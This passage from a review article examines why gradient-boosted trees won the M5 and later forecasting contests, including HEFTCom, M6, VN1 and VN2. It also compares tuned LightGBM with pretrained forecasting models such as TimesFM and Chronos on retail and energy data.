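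The theory also casts doubt on the usual explanation for In's separate shop and department models, which is that similar products belong together. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split M4's monthly series into ten groups at random, fitted a linear model to each, and beat a single model fitted to all the series. The series in a random group have nothing particular in common, so the gain came purely from the extra flexibility. The 2% that Nodalpoints gained from one model per shop may have a similar cause, although large trees are already far more flexible than a linear formula. Comparing the shop models with models trained on random groups of the same size would show whether it does.

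### Noise, zeros and useful covariates

Another explanation is that sales tables have properties that trees handle well. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) studied those properties on ordinary tables in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They tuned trees and neural networks on 45 data sets, mostly with around 10,000 training rows, and the trees did better. They then altered the data to find out why. Adding useless columns hurt plain networks more than trees. Smoothing the target hurt trees more than networks, so part of the trees' lead seems to come from fitting irregular patterns with sharp jumps. Replacing the columns with mixtures of one another reversed the ranking.

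An M5 table seems to have the properties that favoured trees in the 2022 benchmark. Price, weekday and last week's sales are each meaningful on their own, sales jump on particular days, and many of the 80 or so columns are nearly redundant. However, the benchmark excluded time series, and M5's table has 59 million rows. The finding is also dated. In 2025 TabPFN's developers reported that their network, pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the size at which trees had won in 2022.

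In M5, trees trailed on single products, where the zeros are, although they should have had their largest lead there if they were especially good with zeros. Jeon and Seong's networks had lower errors than In's trees on all three product levels. Both teams used about 100 similar columns and the Tweedie loss, so among the top entries this comparison comes closest to changing only the learner. Zanotti's networks, which had no lag columns, did worse than trees on the same kind of series. A network's inputs and training seem to matter more here than whether a team uses a network at all.

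There may also be little left to learn about sales of a single product in a single shop. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, tried a deliberately crude method on the data of the uncertainty contest. For each product in each shop, he took the quantiles of all its past sales, separately for each weekday, and ignored prices, holidays and trends. The method's loss on the product-shop series was 0.310, which he judges competitive with the top 50 entries at that level. It beat standard count distributions such as the Poisson, whose loss was 0.360, but the organisers' ARIMA benchmark, which ignores that sales are whole numbers but follows recent changes, seems to have done better than the crude method. The crude method was far behind on the totals.

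The covariates are the strongest part of this explanation, but M5 was a poor place to see their effect. Kolassa points out that Walmart follows an "everyday low price" strategy with few promotions. Its sales are therefore easier to forecast with exponential smoothing than those of a retailer that runs a new offer every week, where price, display and type of promotion all change demand and its variability. Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests fit this view, since removing prices and events barely hurt LightGBM on M5 but hurt it a great deal on Dominick's. If Kolassa is right, M5 understates the advantage of methods that can use covariates over those that can't. Networks can use covariates too, so this is a stronger reason to prefer trees to exponential smoothing than to prefer them to networks.

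### Popularity, one month and the score

Trees may have filled the top places simply because most teams used them. If 900 of 1,000 serious teams used LightGBM, the other 100 used networks, and the two were equally good, LightGBM would take 45 of the top 50 places on average and have a 90% chance of winning. Of the 17 leading M5 methods that the organisers could describe, 16 (94%) used boosted trees. This is evidence that trees forecast better only if clearly fewer than 94% of all serious teams used them, and nobody has published that share.

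Plenty of evidence shows that LightGBM was popular. Besides the public notebooks, the contest's forum had about 600 discussion topics. *Exploring the social influence of Kaggle virtual community on the M5 competition* (2021) analyses the posts and the network of people who answered each other, and identifies the participants who did most to spread information about LightGBM. It does not measure how much they influenced anyone's choice of method. Wellens and colleagues attribute LightGBM's popularity to its ease of use and note that an undergraduate with little forecasting experience won. Other contests raise the same difficulty. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that boosted trees were the most common model in an earlier contest on the energy use of buildings, and that every winning solution included them.

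LightGBM was popular partly because it had helped to win Favorita and Recruit, and entrants could check it against alternatives on their own validation windows. Anderer found that it consistently beat DeepAR on single products, and Lainder and Wolfinger's own trials also favoured it overall. Such private comparisons are biased towards the tool a team knows best, but they are still evidence. Neural networks also contributed to the second- and third-placed entries, so if few teams used them, they did better than their share of entries would predict.

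The single test month is another reason for doubt. Kolassa, taking up a point from Ma and Fildes, observes that a contest rewards risky forecasts. Most entrants care little whether they come 20th or 50th, so a forecast with a small chance of the top ten is worth more to them than a safe one. With thousands of entrants, some of those risks will pay off in any given month. This helps to explain who won, and it makes the result weaker evidence about learners. In Ma and Fildes' experiment, two LightGBM models with different horizon strategies were 0.150 apart in the final month, far more than the 0.016 by which In's trees beat Jeon and Seong's networks.

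The scoring favoured trees in that comparison because most of the weight was on the totals, where In was ahead. Jeon and Seong ranked above him when every series was weighted equally.

Kolassa found that the prize-winners' advantage over exponential smoothing was uneven. The winner, In, had a lower squared error than exponential smoothing on 58.5% of the series, and exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners on 19.3%. Anderer beat it on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to Anderer's whole-number forecasts. For a product that sells an average of 0.3 units a day, forecasting either 0 or 1 gives a larger squared error than forecasting 0.3. Rounding is thus a second reason, besides the missing lags, for Anderer's poor results on single products, though he still finished second under the competition's scoring.

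### Did exponential smoothing beat 92.5% of the field?

Only 7.5% of teams beat the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each shop. Kolassa offers this figure as a very rough prior for anyone's chance of beating the method. His heading is "With probability 92.5%, Exponential Smoothing will be best for you", a reading he calls provocative.

The figure counts teams, and a team's result depends on its effort and choice of final entry as well as its method. Kolassa acknowledges that many teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, although most of those that continued to the last phase also lost to exponential smoothing. Most of the losing teams probably used the same software as the winners, so the figure measures how hard the contest was for a typical entrant rather than how well a particular method performed.

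The benchmark was also chosen in hindsight. Makridakis and colleagues ran 24 benchmarks and compared the teams with the most accurate one. A retailer in early 2020 would not have known which of the 24 to pick. 36% of teams beat a forecast that repeated last week's sales, which also takes almost no work to produce.

More direct evidence is more favourable to boosted trees. The LightGBM entry with minimal work on its columns came 59th, in the top 1.1%. Long, Bui and colleagues, in *Scalable probabilistic forecasting in retail with gradient boosted trees*, report that a much simpler design, with models trained on aggregated sales and forecasts passed down to the products, would have entered the top 50. Both of Ma and Fildes' single LightGBM models beat exponential smoothing in the final month, the recursive one only narrowly. Skilled practitioners produced all of these results, and the last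 two came after the contest, when the useful columns were public. A competent user with a well-tested method has a much better chance than 7.5%.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Kolassa argues that if low effort explains the losses, then beating exponential smoothing takes more than plugging together a machine-learning pipeline. The organisers' global benchmarks also failed to beat it, which supports his point. The 92.5% figure is now often repeated, and the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* misstates it as the share of all submissions that the method outperformed. It is the share of the 5,507 final entries, whereas teams made 88,136 submissions in total.

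Kolassa also questions what the extra accuracy is worth. If a shop sells three units of a product a week, has none in stock and can order only in packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is four or six. Of 929 products at a European retailer he worked with, only 18% came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12. He expects accuracy to matter much more during promotions, when a shop sells many packs.

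In their one-page *Reply to the Commentaries* (2021), Makridakis and a fellow organiser respond to comments on their article about the future of human expertise in forecasting. They agree with the feedback and clarify some of their conclusions about machine learning, but the reply does not settle how well any of these explanations hold up.

### Will a different method win next time?

Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues object in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022) that every M competition has had a different winner. M5 was the first that pure machine learning won, and they suggest it may also be the last. They complain that forecasters often cannot say why their methods work, and propose that future entrants submit an explanation with their forecasts.

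A questionnaire sent to 73 forecasting experts drew 17 replies, and seven experts were interviewed. Of those who explained in their own words why machine learning had won this time, 60% mentioned the data set. Several interviewees mentioned luck. One said that finishing first in M5 was no better than finishing fifth or tenth, and noted that the fourth-placed approach from M4 had come 47th in M5, still in the top 1%. The same expert credited LightGBM's success to cross-learning.

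These opinions come from a small group and don't test any explanation. They also don't support the article's main suggestion, because most respondents rejected the idea that the result was a coincidence. The pattern of changing winners holds only within the M series. On Kaggle, before M5 began, XGBoost had won the 2015 Rossmann contest and boosted trees had shared the wins at Favorita and Recruit.

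It is fair to ask for explanations before the results are known, and Bojer and Meldgaard had partly provided them in their hypotheses about M5. They made testable claims about the role of pooling and covariates, but gave no reason to expect trees to beat neural networks.

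## Contests since M5: energy, finance, retail and inventory

Boosted trees have kept winning contests since M5, on data quite unlike Walmart's sales, though they have also lost some. Many of the newer contests ask for a decision as well as a forecast, such as how much electricity to sell or how many units to order. This makes it harder to judge the forecasting model, because a good decision rule can make up for a mediocre forecast. Several of the newer contests run live, so entrants forecast days that have not happened yet and the answers cannot leak into their models.

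### A university's electricity bill, 2021

In 2021 the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society, part of an engineering association, challenged entrants to reduce the electricity bill of Monash University in Melbourne. They forecast the demand of six buildings and the output of six rooftop solar installations at 15-minute intervals for November 2020, then scheduled teaching and battery charging for that month. Forty-nine individuals or teams took part. They could use the month's actual weather and electricity prices, which a real operator would have to forecast.

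*Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2022) compares the seven shortlisted entries. Its error measure divides a forecast's absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data.

| Team | Method for building demand | Error, buildings | Error, solar | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA&RE | LightGBM | 0.841 | 0.647 | $328,359 |
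| RB | Random forest | 0.807 | 0.485 | $335,107 |
| HRI | Median of the last eight weeks | 1.089 | 0.623 | $339,160 |
| EVERGi | LightGBM | 0.959 | 0.656 | $340,726 |
| QSZU-PolyU | Several, including neural networks | 0.835 | 0.715 | $342,810 |
| FRESNO | ARIMA, trees and others | 0.921 | 2.820 (faulty entry) | $357,210 |
| AS | Random forests | 0.945 | 0.750 | $363,168 |

The winners, Mahdi Abolghasemi and Rasul Esmaeilbeigi (MA&RE), averaged two LightGBM models for each series, one with daily and one with hourly weather data. In their trials, random forests were about as accurate, but they preferred LightGBM because it trained much faster. Richard Bean (RB) won the prize for the best forecast with a random forest that had a 13% lower average error over the 12 series. Most of his lead came from the solar series.

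Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi probably owed their lower cost more to scheduling than to forecasting. They looked for the schedule with the lowest average cost across six forecasts, while most other teams used only one. Forecast accuracy was only weakly related to cost, partly because the error measure weighted all series equally although one building accounted for most of the bill. HRI used the median of past weeks as its forecast, with no weather data, and its bill was only 3% above the winner's. EVERGi, the other LightGBM team, left one of the two batteries idle by mistake and would otherwise have had the second-lowest cost.

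Bergmeir and colleagues suppose that trees did well because the data had many gaps, but nobody tested this. Also, 12 series are too few to rank methods with results this close.

A year later, 78 teams entered the BigDEAL Challenge on electricity demand and its daily peaks. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*, a 2023 report on one entry, describes how boosted trees with carefully selected inputs came third in the qualifying match. For the final, the team switched to a more complex LightGBM model that forecasts a probability distribution, and came sixth.

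### Wind and solar power, 2024

The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition (HEFTCom) ran live from 20 February to 19 May 2024. Every morning, entrants forecast the next day's combined output of Hornsea 1, a 1.2-gigawatt wind farm off the English coast, and all solar panels in East England, which had a capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts. They gave nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for each half-hour. Sixty-six teams submitted at least once, and 24 completed the contest.

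*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) gives the average pinball losses in megawatt-hours, where lower is better.

| Place | Team | All hours | 8 am to 8 pm | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SVK | 22.18 | 30.88 | 13.48 |
| 2 | UI BUD | 23.18 | 30.60 | 15.74 |
| 3 | Rnt | 24.64 | 31.93 | 17.35 |
| 4 | GEB | 25.16 | 33.32 | 16.99 |
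| 5 | BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 33.30 | 17.38 |

SVK won with CatBoost, training separate wind and solar models for each of three weather services. Each model produced all nine quantiles at once, using a CatBoost loss function that sums their pinball losses. The inputs were weather forecasts at different locations, the same values shifted in time or differenced, and calendar variables. For each quantile, a linear regression then combined the 27 forecasts from the three weather services. SVK tuned only the number of trees and left the other settings at their defaults. The inputs were almost all numerical, so CatBoost's ordered statistics for categories can't have contributed much.

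The result is only limited evidence for CatBoost. SVK estimated on 2023 data that adding the third weather service, which the organisers had not supplied, cut its loss by 8%, more than its 4% lead over UI BUD. Rnt used no trees and came third, ahead of GEB, a LightGBM team. Rnt fed the internal representations of its own AI weather model into neural networks that predicted wind and solar output.

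Browell and colleagues conclude that results depended heavily on implementation. Most teams used boosted trees, combined several models, selected their inputs and tuned their settings, yet the 24 ranked teams' scores ranged from 22.18 to 55.13. The leading teams selected inputs by testing them on held-out data or measuring their importance in a model, while lower-ranked teams relied on exploring the data beforehand.

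A cable fault widened the gap between the teams. From 19 January it limited Hornsea 1 to exporting only part of its power, and the training data contained no comparable period. A tree model trained on normal years will still forecast full output in a strong wind. Teams that forecast wind separately could cap that forecast at the remaining capacity, but teams that forecast wind and solar together found it much harder to adapt. The organisers' simple benchmark did not account for the fault and scored 53.58.

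GEB's solar forecasts had the same weakness. Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* that solar capacity had grown from 2,609 to 2,741 megawatts, so output on sunny days could now exceed anything in the training data. Their LightGBM models forecast too little, as trees do when a series rises above its past range. The team fitted a small regression to the latest days to scale up the forecasts. If output grows in proportion to capacity, a forecast of 2,000 megawatts should become about 2,100.

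A parallel contest turned the forecasts into money. Each team sold $x$ megawatt-hours a day ahead at the price $\pi_D$. The organisers settled the difference from actual output $y$ at a second price $\pi_S$, which moved against the team as the difference grew:

$$R = x\,\pi_D + (y-x)\big(\pi_S - 0.07\,(y-x)\big).$$

$R$ is highest when $x = y - (\pi_S - \pi_D)/0.14$. If output will be 500 megawatt-hours, $\pi_D$ is £60 and $\pi_S$ is £74, a team earns the most by selling 400 in advance, which brings in £30,700, compared with £30,000 for selling all 500. Nobody knows $y$, $\pi_D$ or $\pi_S$ at the time of the sale, so SVK calculated the best sale for past half-hours and trained boosted trees to predict it directly from its own generation forecasts, the calendar and average prices. SVK won this contest too, with £88.88 million. Rnt mostly sold its median forecast and came second with £88.29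 million. The market's own wind forecasts influence the price difference, so Rnt may have gained because its forecast errors differed from everyone else's.

### M6: little to find in share prices

Entrants in M6 forecast the relative returns of 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds in 12 four-week rounds, from March 2022 to early 2023. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio.

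The score is the average squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and those of the actual outcome. A forecast of 20% for each fifth has cumulative probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset ends up in the lowest fifth, the true values are all 1 and the score is 0.24. If it ends up in the middle fifth, the score is 0.08. Over all 100 assets, this uninformative forecast always averages 0.16, apart from ties. Someone who picks one fifth at random for each asset and gives it a probability of 100% scores 0.32 on average, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily.

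*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat the benchmark score of 0.16, and none by as much as 2.5%. Three teams beat it in every round. The organisers sorted the leading teams by method, counting combinations of machine learning with time-series methods as machine learning.

| Method | Top 5% of teams | Top 10% | Top 20% |
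|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series methods | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Machine learning | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Human judgement, alone or combined | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Not specified | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The categories do not separate trees from networks, but no approach had a clear advantage. This fits the very small gains that CatBoost made on US stock returns in Rahimikia and colleagues' tests. A flexible model needs a repeatable pattern to fit, and four-week returns relative to other assets contain very little of one. Most teams did not beat the benchmark, but an average of all the teams' forecasts did, because their overconfident errors partly cancelled.

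Filip Staněk won the combined ranking for forecasts and portfolios without using trees, placing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. His forecasting method used a hypernetwork, a neural network that sets the parameters of another model, to adapt one shared design to each asset. In his 2024 article, *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, he admits that his portfolio strategy raises the chance of a good rank but has a negative expected return. Kolassa had seen the same incentive to pursue rank in M5.

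### VN1: two impressive latecomers

VN1, another retail contest, ran from 12 September to 17 October 2024. Entrants forecast 13 weeks of sales for about 15,000 combinations of product, client and warehouse. The score penalised both the size of the errors and any overall tendency to forecast too much or too little. The five best (lowest) scores were 0.4637, 0.4657, 0.4758, 0.4774 and 0.4808.

Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners, reports that LightGBM and ensembles did well in VN1, but that surprisingly few participants beat a forecast of no change. This agrees with the warning from M5 about plugging together a machine-learning pipeline. Zanotti got poor results with LightGBM on the VN1 data, but entrants who adapted its settings to those data did well with it.

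Two pretrained forecasting models have since matched or beaten the winners. Nixtla's *VN1 Forecasting Competition* reports that TimeGPT, a model Nixtla sells, scored 0.4651, which would have been second place. Nixtla did not train it on the contest data or use prices, and its only data cleaning was to remove the zeros before each product's first sale. By contrast, the top five entries combined several models with hand-built input columns. TimeGPT could not have entered officially because the rules required open-source solutions and the model is available only through Nixtla's service.

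In February 2025, four months after the contest, Xiaobin Zhang published another rerun, *Achieving 1st Place in the VN1 Forecasting Competition with Fine-Tuned Moirai Model*. Zhang trained Moirai-Base, a pretrained model from Salesforce, a little further on VN1's 183 weeks of history and reports a better score than any entrant's.

Both experiments were run after the answers were public, which matters when the margins are this small. TimeGPT's lead over the real runner-up is 0.0006, or 0.1%. Nixtla chose the long-horizon version of its model, and Zhang had to decide how much further training to do. Anyone who can score several such choices against the answers and report the best will look stronger than an entrant who had to commit to one. Nixtla also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The reruns are still good evidence that a pretrained model can come close to a carefully built ensemble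 on retail data with very little work, but they are weak evidence that either model would have placed first or second in October 2024.

### VN2: from a forecast to an order

In VN2, the follow-up contest, entrants decided how much stock to buy for 599 pairs of shop and product, using 157 weeks of sales history. They placed an order for every pair once a week for six weeks. An order placed at the end of one week arrived after two full weeks, in time for the third. Each unit of unmet demand cost €1, and each unit left on the shelf at the end of a week cost €0.20.

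Bartosz Szabłowski won with a total cost of €3,763, 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark of €4,334. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes a global forecasting model and a simple ordering rule. Szabłowski made direct forecasts with CatBoost, training a separate model on all 599 series for each of the next three weeks.

**Stock-outs.** About 10.6% of the weekly records came from weeks when the product was out of stock, and sales in those weeks were zero whatever the demand. Szabłowski treated these zeros as missing, both as targets and in every lag and rolling statistic. If a product sells 6, 7, 0 and 5 units and was out of stock in the third week, its average is 6 instead of 4.5. He then filled the gaps in the input columns with the series' median. CatBoost can handle missing values itself, but he did not want the trees to use the gaps as a signal.

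**Scaling.** Average sales ranged from 0.3 to almost 99 units a week. For each series and week, Szabłowski computed a scale factor,

$$s = \max(53 \times \text{mean sales over the last 53 weeks, counting only weeks in stock},\; 1),$$

and divided both the target and the sales-based columns by it. (Series with short histories got a provisional average.) A product that usually sells 2 units has a factor of 106, and one that sells 80 has a factor of 4,240. A rise from 2 to 3 and a rise from 80 to 120 then look identical, from 0.019 to 0.028, so the trees can learn one rule for both. He multiplied the forecasts by the factor at the end, which also eases the trees' trouble with trends.

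Training on squared errors of the scaled sales kept large sellers from dominating. But Szabłowski chose settings such as tree depth and learning rate by comparing absolute errors in actual units, which gave large sellers more influence again.

Training rows from the latest year had a weight of 1, those from the year before 0.5, and those from the year before that 0.25. The latest year had about 57% of the total weight for a series with a full history. The Favorita winner discarded old rows altogether. Weighting keeps some of the older data, which is useful for weekly series because each week of the year occurs only about three times in each.

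The week of the year was the most important column, with 22% of the importance in the one-week-ahead model and over 35% in the other two. The latest week's sales had less than 3% in all three. At Favorita, recent averages had accounted for nearly all the importance, but here the scale factor already supplied each product's sales level, so the trees only had to learn deviations from it. Szabłowski measured importance on the training rows, so the figures may overstate the importance of columns that helped the model memorise them.

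The model used shop, product, series and week of the year as categories, and CatBoost's handling of categories depends on the order of the rows. Szabłowski's report never mentions the calendar-order option, `has_time`, so he probably kept the default random order. That may have done little harm, because scaling removes much of the growth that makes averages over a random order misleading. He says he compared CatBoost with LightGBM and random forests on the same columns, with similar tuning effort, but gives no figures. He doesn't recommend the series labels for everyday use, because they don't help with a new shop or product.

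**The ordering rule** starts from the costs. One more unit on the shelf is worth having if the chance of selling it, times €1, exceeds the chance of not selling it, times €0.20. The two are equal when the chance of a sale is one in six, so the shelf should hold enough to cover demand five times out of six. For a normal distribution, that means 0.967 standard deviations above the average. Szabłowski had no forecast of the spread, so he approximated it from the forecast $\hat{D}$ for the delivery week, and set the target stock at

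$$B = \hat{D} + 0.967\,\phi\,\sqrt{\hat{D}},$$

where he chose $\phi$ (phi), a single number for all products, to give the lowest total cost on held-out weeks.

Suppose a shop has 10 units left, 4 more arrive next week and none the week after, and the forecasts for the next three weeks are 6, 5 and 9. After two weeks the shop should have 10 + 4 − 6 − 5 = 3 units. With $\phi = 1$ the target for the third week is 9 + 0.967 × 3, or about 12, so the shop orders 12 − 3 = 9. If the projected stock exceeds the target, the shop orders nothing.

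The benchmark combined a seasonally adjusted average of the last 13 weeks with a fixed rule to hold four weeks of stock regardless of the two costs. Part of the 13.2% saving must therefore come from Szabłowski's ordering rule. CatBoost's share is unknown because he did not publish a run that pairs his rule with the simple forecast, or his forecast with the simple rule.

### Zindi contests, 2022 to 2026

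Trees have also won several contests on Zindi, a contest platform with a focus on Africa. In a 2022 contest on retail inventory for the watch company Fossil, the winner averaged about 140 LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost models. Nelly43 (2023) estimates in *1st Place Solution* that the models took just under an hour to train.

Participants in a 2024 contest on network traffic used more varied approaches. One combined LightGBM and CatBoost with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another had limited success with a graph neural network, which is designed for linked series. In the same discussion, Emil (2024) reports that switching to an average of past values combined with a linear trend improved the score by 0.02.

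The Barbados Traffic Analysis Challenge ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and had 222 active participants, who predicted road congestion at several horizons. The entry that came first on the hidden data used LightGBM with hand-built columns describing how traffic had changed over time (21db, 2026, *1st Place Solution (private lb)*).

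## Boosted trees against pretrained forecasting models, 2025 to 2026

The VN1 reruns suggested that a pretrained forecasting model can match a contest-winning ensemble with little work, but Nixtla and Zhang ran them after the answers were public. Several studies from 2026 give better evidence because they test pretrained models and boosted trees with lags and covariates on the same series. The trees are still ahead on nearly every retail sales data set, while the pretrained models are ahead or level on energy data, depending partly on how much history the trees can train on.

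### How a pretrained model forecasts

A forecaster who uses LightGBM trains it on the series to be forecast. The developers of a pretrained model train it once, on a huge and varied collection of real and artificial series, and then fix its parameters. The user supplies only the recent past of a new series, called the context, and gets a forecast. Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting.

Most of these models work similarly. The program rescales the series, cuts the context into patches of, for example, 32 time steps, and turns each patch into a vector. A neural network, usually a transformer, combines information across the patches and outputs several quantiles for each future period. In pretraining, the developers hide part of each series, compare the network's output with the hidden values, and adjust the parameters. Users don't need to build lag columns, because the network finds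 the weekly cycle or the latest level directly from the context.

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) lists the inputs that several of these models accept, and *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) does the same for a wider range of models. The table combines the two lists.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Future covariates |
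|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | Direct inputs |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google | 200 million | Through a separate linear regression |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 11 million | None in practice |
| Timestral | Mistral | 209 million | Direct inputs |

Kaljevic and colleagues list Moirai 2.0 as unable to use covariates, but Genov and colleagues tried it with covariates and dropped that version because the forecasts were worse.

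### Learning the effect of a price cut

LightGBM learns during training how a price cut or a sunny day affects the target. A pretrained model has to infer the effect from the context, as *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (Auer, Parthipan and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose a product sells about 10 units a day at its normal price, and its context includes six days on offer, each with sales of about 20. If the shop plans another such offer, the model can forecast 20. If the context contains no offers, the model has no data from which to estimate the effect, whereas a LightGBM model trained on thousands of products can learn from offers on the others.

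A model needs training to make this kind of inference, but public series with useful covariates are scarce. Auer and colleagues therefore made their own. They took ordinary series, added the effect of one or more other series to each, and gave the network all of them. An added effect could apply only when one of the series was above a certain level. To forecast the altered series well, the network had to find the effect in the context. Their model beat other pretrained models on 9 of 11 data sets with covariates. *Baguan-TS* (2026) instead searches the series' past for stretches that resemble the latest one and gives them to the network as examples, along with what followed them.

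The TimesFM 2.5 model takes only past values as input. Its software fits a linear regression on the covariates, uses the model to forecast the residuals, and adds the two parts. This is a simple version of the detrending used with trees, except that the regression removes the effect of the covariates instead of a trend.

EnergyBench, a live benchmark of forecasts for Europe's electricity markets, shows how much these inputs help. At 11:30 each morning, half an hour before the day-ahead auction closes, every model forecasts the next day's price, wind output, solar output and demand for six market zones at 15-minute intervals. The operators freeze one set of inputs at that moment, including forecasts from three weather models. They score each model by dividing its absolute error by the error from repeating last week's values, so lower is better.

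Ten pretrained models ran both with and without the covariates from 2 October to 2 November 2026. Covariates cut their errors by 37% to 51% overall, by 64% to 73% on wind and by 48% to 61% on solar. Chronos-2's error fell from 0.569 to 0.295. Demand forecasts changed little for most models, because demand follows daily and weekly cycles that the context already contains. But TimesFM 2.5's error on demand rose by 31%, because its regression, fitted to 28 days, extrapolated poorly.

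A benchmark without covariates is little help in choosing a model, and it also puts trees at a disadvantage. On EnergyBench, a LightGBM model with two years of lags and no weather data scored 0.662, worse than nearly all the pretrained models without weather data. A LightGBM model trained on only 28 days, but with weather data, did better, scoring 0.337.

Two widely used general benchmarks lack a strong tree baseline. According to *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), GIFT-Eval includes no tree models, and fev-bench runs CatBoost without covariates, even though 46 of its 100 tasks have them by Genov and colleagues' count. Kaljevic and colleagues' comparison also leaves out trees. A high rank in any of these comparisons is not evidence that a model beats a well-built LightGBM entry.

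### Retail sales: the trees stay ahead

Iyer and Dabbeeru ran the fullest retail comparison, on the nine data sets from four retailers for which they had tuned LightGBM. The forecasts covered 28 days for the daily data (M5 and Favorita) and eight weeks for the weekly data (the other seven). They used the pretrained models as published, and ran TimesFM 2.5 with and without the plan (the known future prices, promotions and events). They also trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer, an established neural network that accepts covariates, with fixed settings. The table gives WRMSSE averaged over the levels of each hierarchy and over four to six test windows. The "world model" is their own tuned neural network, which keeps a running state for each product.

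| Data set | LightGBM | World model | Average of the two | TimesFM with plan | TimesFM, past sales only | Chronos-Bolt | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.817 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.741 |
| Cheese | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.477 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.600 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.357 | 0.332 | 0.476 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.457 |
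| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.815 |
| Snack crackers | 0.778 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 1.079 | 2.316 | 0.959 |
| Breakfast products | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.571 |
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 | 1.155 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.428 | 0.403 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.901 |

TimesFM given the plan was the best pretrained model overall. Its error was 3% to 41% higher than LightGBM's on eight data sets and 2% lower on the breakfast products. The breakfast data have the most detailed plan, which records displays and circulars as well as prices, and using it cut TimesFM's error by 30%. The plan did not reduce TimesFM's error on M5.

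Tuning accounts for only part of the gap between LightGBM and TimesFM. On M5, it lowered LightGBM's error by about 6%, while TimesFM's error was 41% higher than LightGBM's.

The comparison is less fair to Timestral. Iyer and Dabbeeru used a small version and averaged its 21 quantiles into one number, a rule they had fixed in advance. On the weekly data a few extreme upper quantiles dominated the average, and Timestral's error on analgesics was 13.892 with the plan, compared with 1.341 without it. On M5 and Favorita, where this did not happen, Timestral did about as well as TimesFM. The study also used Chronos-Bolt, an older model that ran on past sales alone, instead of Chronos-2, which did best in FETS. The main question the study leaves open is how Chronos-2 would compare with a tuned LightGBM on these sales data.

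On M5, Chronos-Bolt did worse than a forecast that repeated last season's sales and scored 1.146. The many zeros in the sales data are a likely reason. Iyer and Dabbeeru avoided median forecasts, which are too low on such data, but the zeros may also hurt the model's forecasts in other ways.

Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested whether 12 pretrained models could predict on which of the next 64 days a product would sell. On a scale where random ordering scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1, a simple seasonal or time-based rule scored 0.043 on M5. The best pretrained model scored 0.013 higher than the rule, and the typical one scored lower.

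The networks seem to hold more information than appears in their forecasts. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a linear classifier on the internal values of six of the models, using past sale days as labels. The classifier ranked days better than the same model's own forecast in 29 of 30 cases. The best of these classifiers beat LightGBM on three of the five data sets, but LightGBM used only past values there, with no prices or events.

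### Trees averaged with a neural network

The average of the LightGBM and world model forecasts is the most accurate in most of the table. Iyer and Dabbeeru also split each data set's results three ways: totals for shops and larger groups, single products, and total sales over the whole forecast window. Of the 27 resulting cases, the average had the lowest error in 22, LightGBM in four and the world model in one.

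The average did less well on the last 24 weeks of the weekly data and the last 84 days of M5, which the researchers had not used to choose settings. It was the most accurate on three of eight data sets, LightGBM on three and the world model on two. The average was never the worst, so it is a safe choice, though often not the most accurate one.

A pretrained model can partly replace the world model, which takes considerable work to build. For single products in single shops, averaging LightGBM's forecasts with TimesFM's gave a lower error than LightGBM alone on eight of the nine data sets, by up to 4.5%. On four of them, this average was at least as accurate as the average of LightGBM and the world model. Adding TimesFM helped even though it was usually less accurate than LightGBM on its own.

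LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model for frequently discounted products on six data sets and clearly less accurate on two. For fast sellers, it was clearly more accurate on six and clearly less accurate on three. These counts overrepresent one retail chain, Dominick's, whose product categories make up five of the six data sets where LightGBM did better in each case. The sixth is the breakfast products data set. The world model was more accurate for both kinds of product on M5 and Favorita. Iyer and Dabbeeru also chose four of the six Dominick's categories because an early version of the world model did worst on them, so the counts probably overstate LightGBM's advantage.

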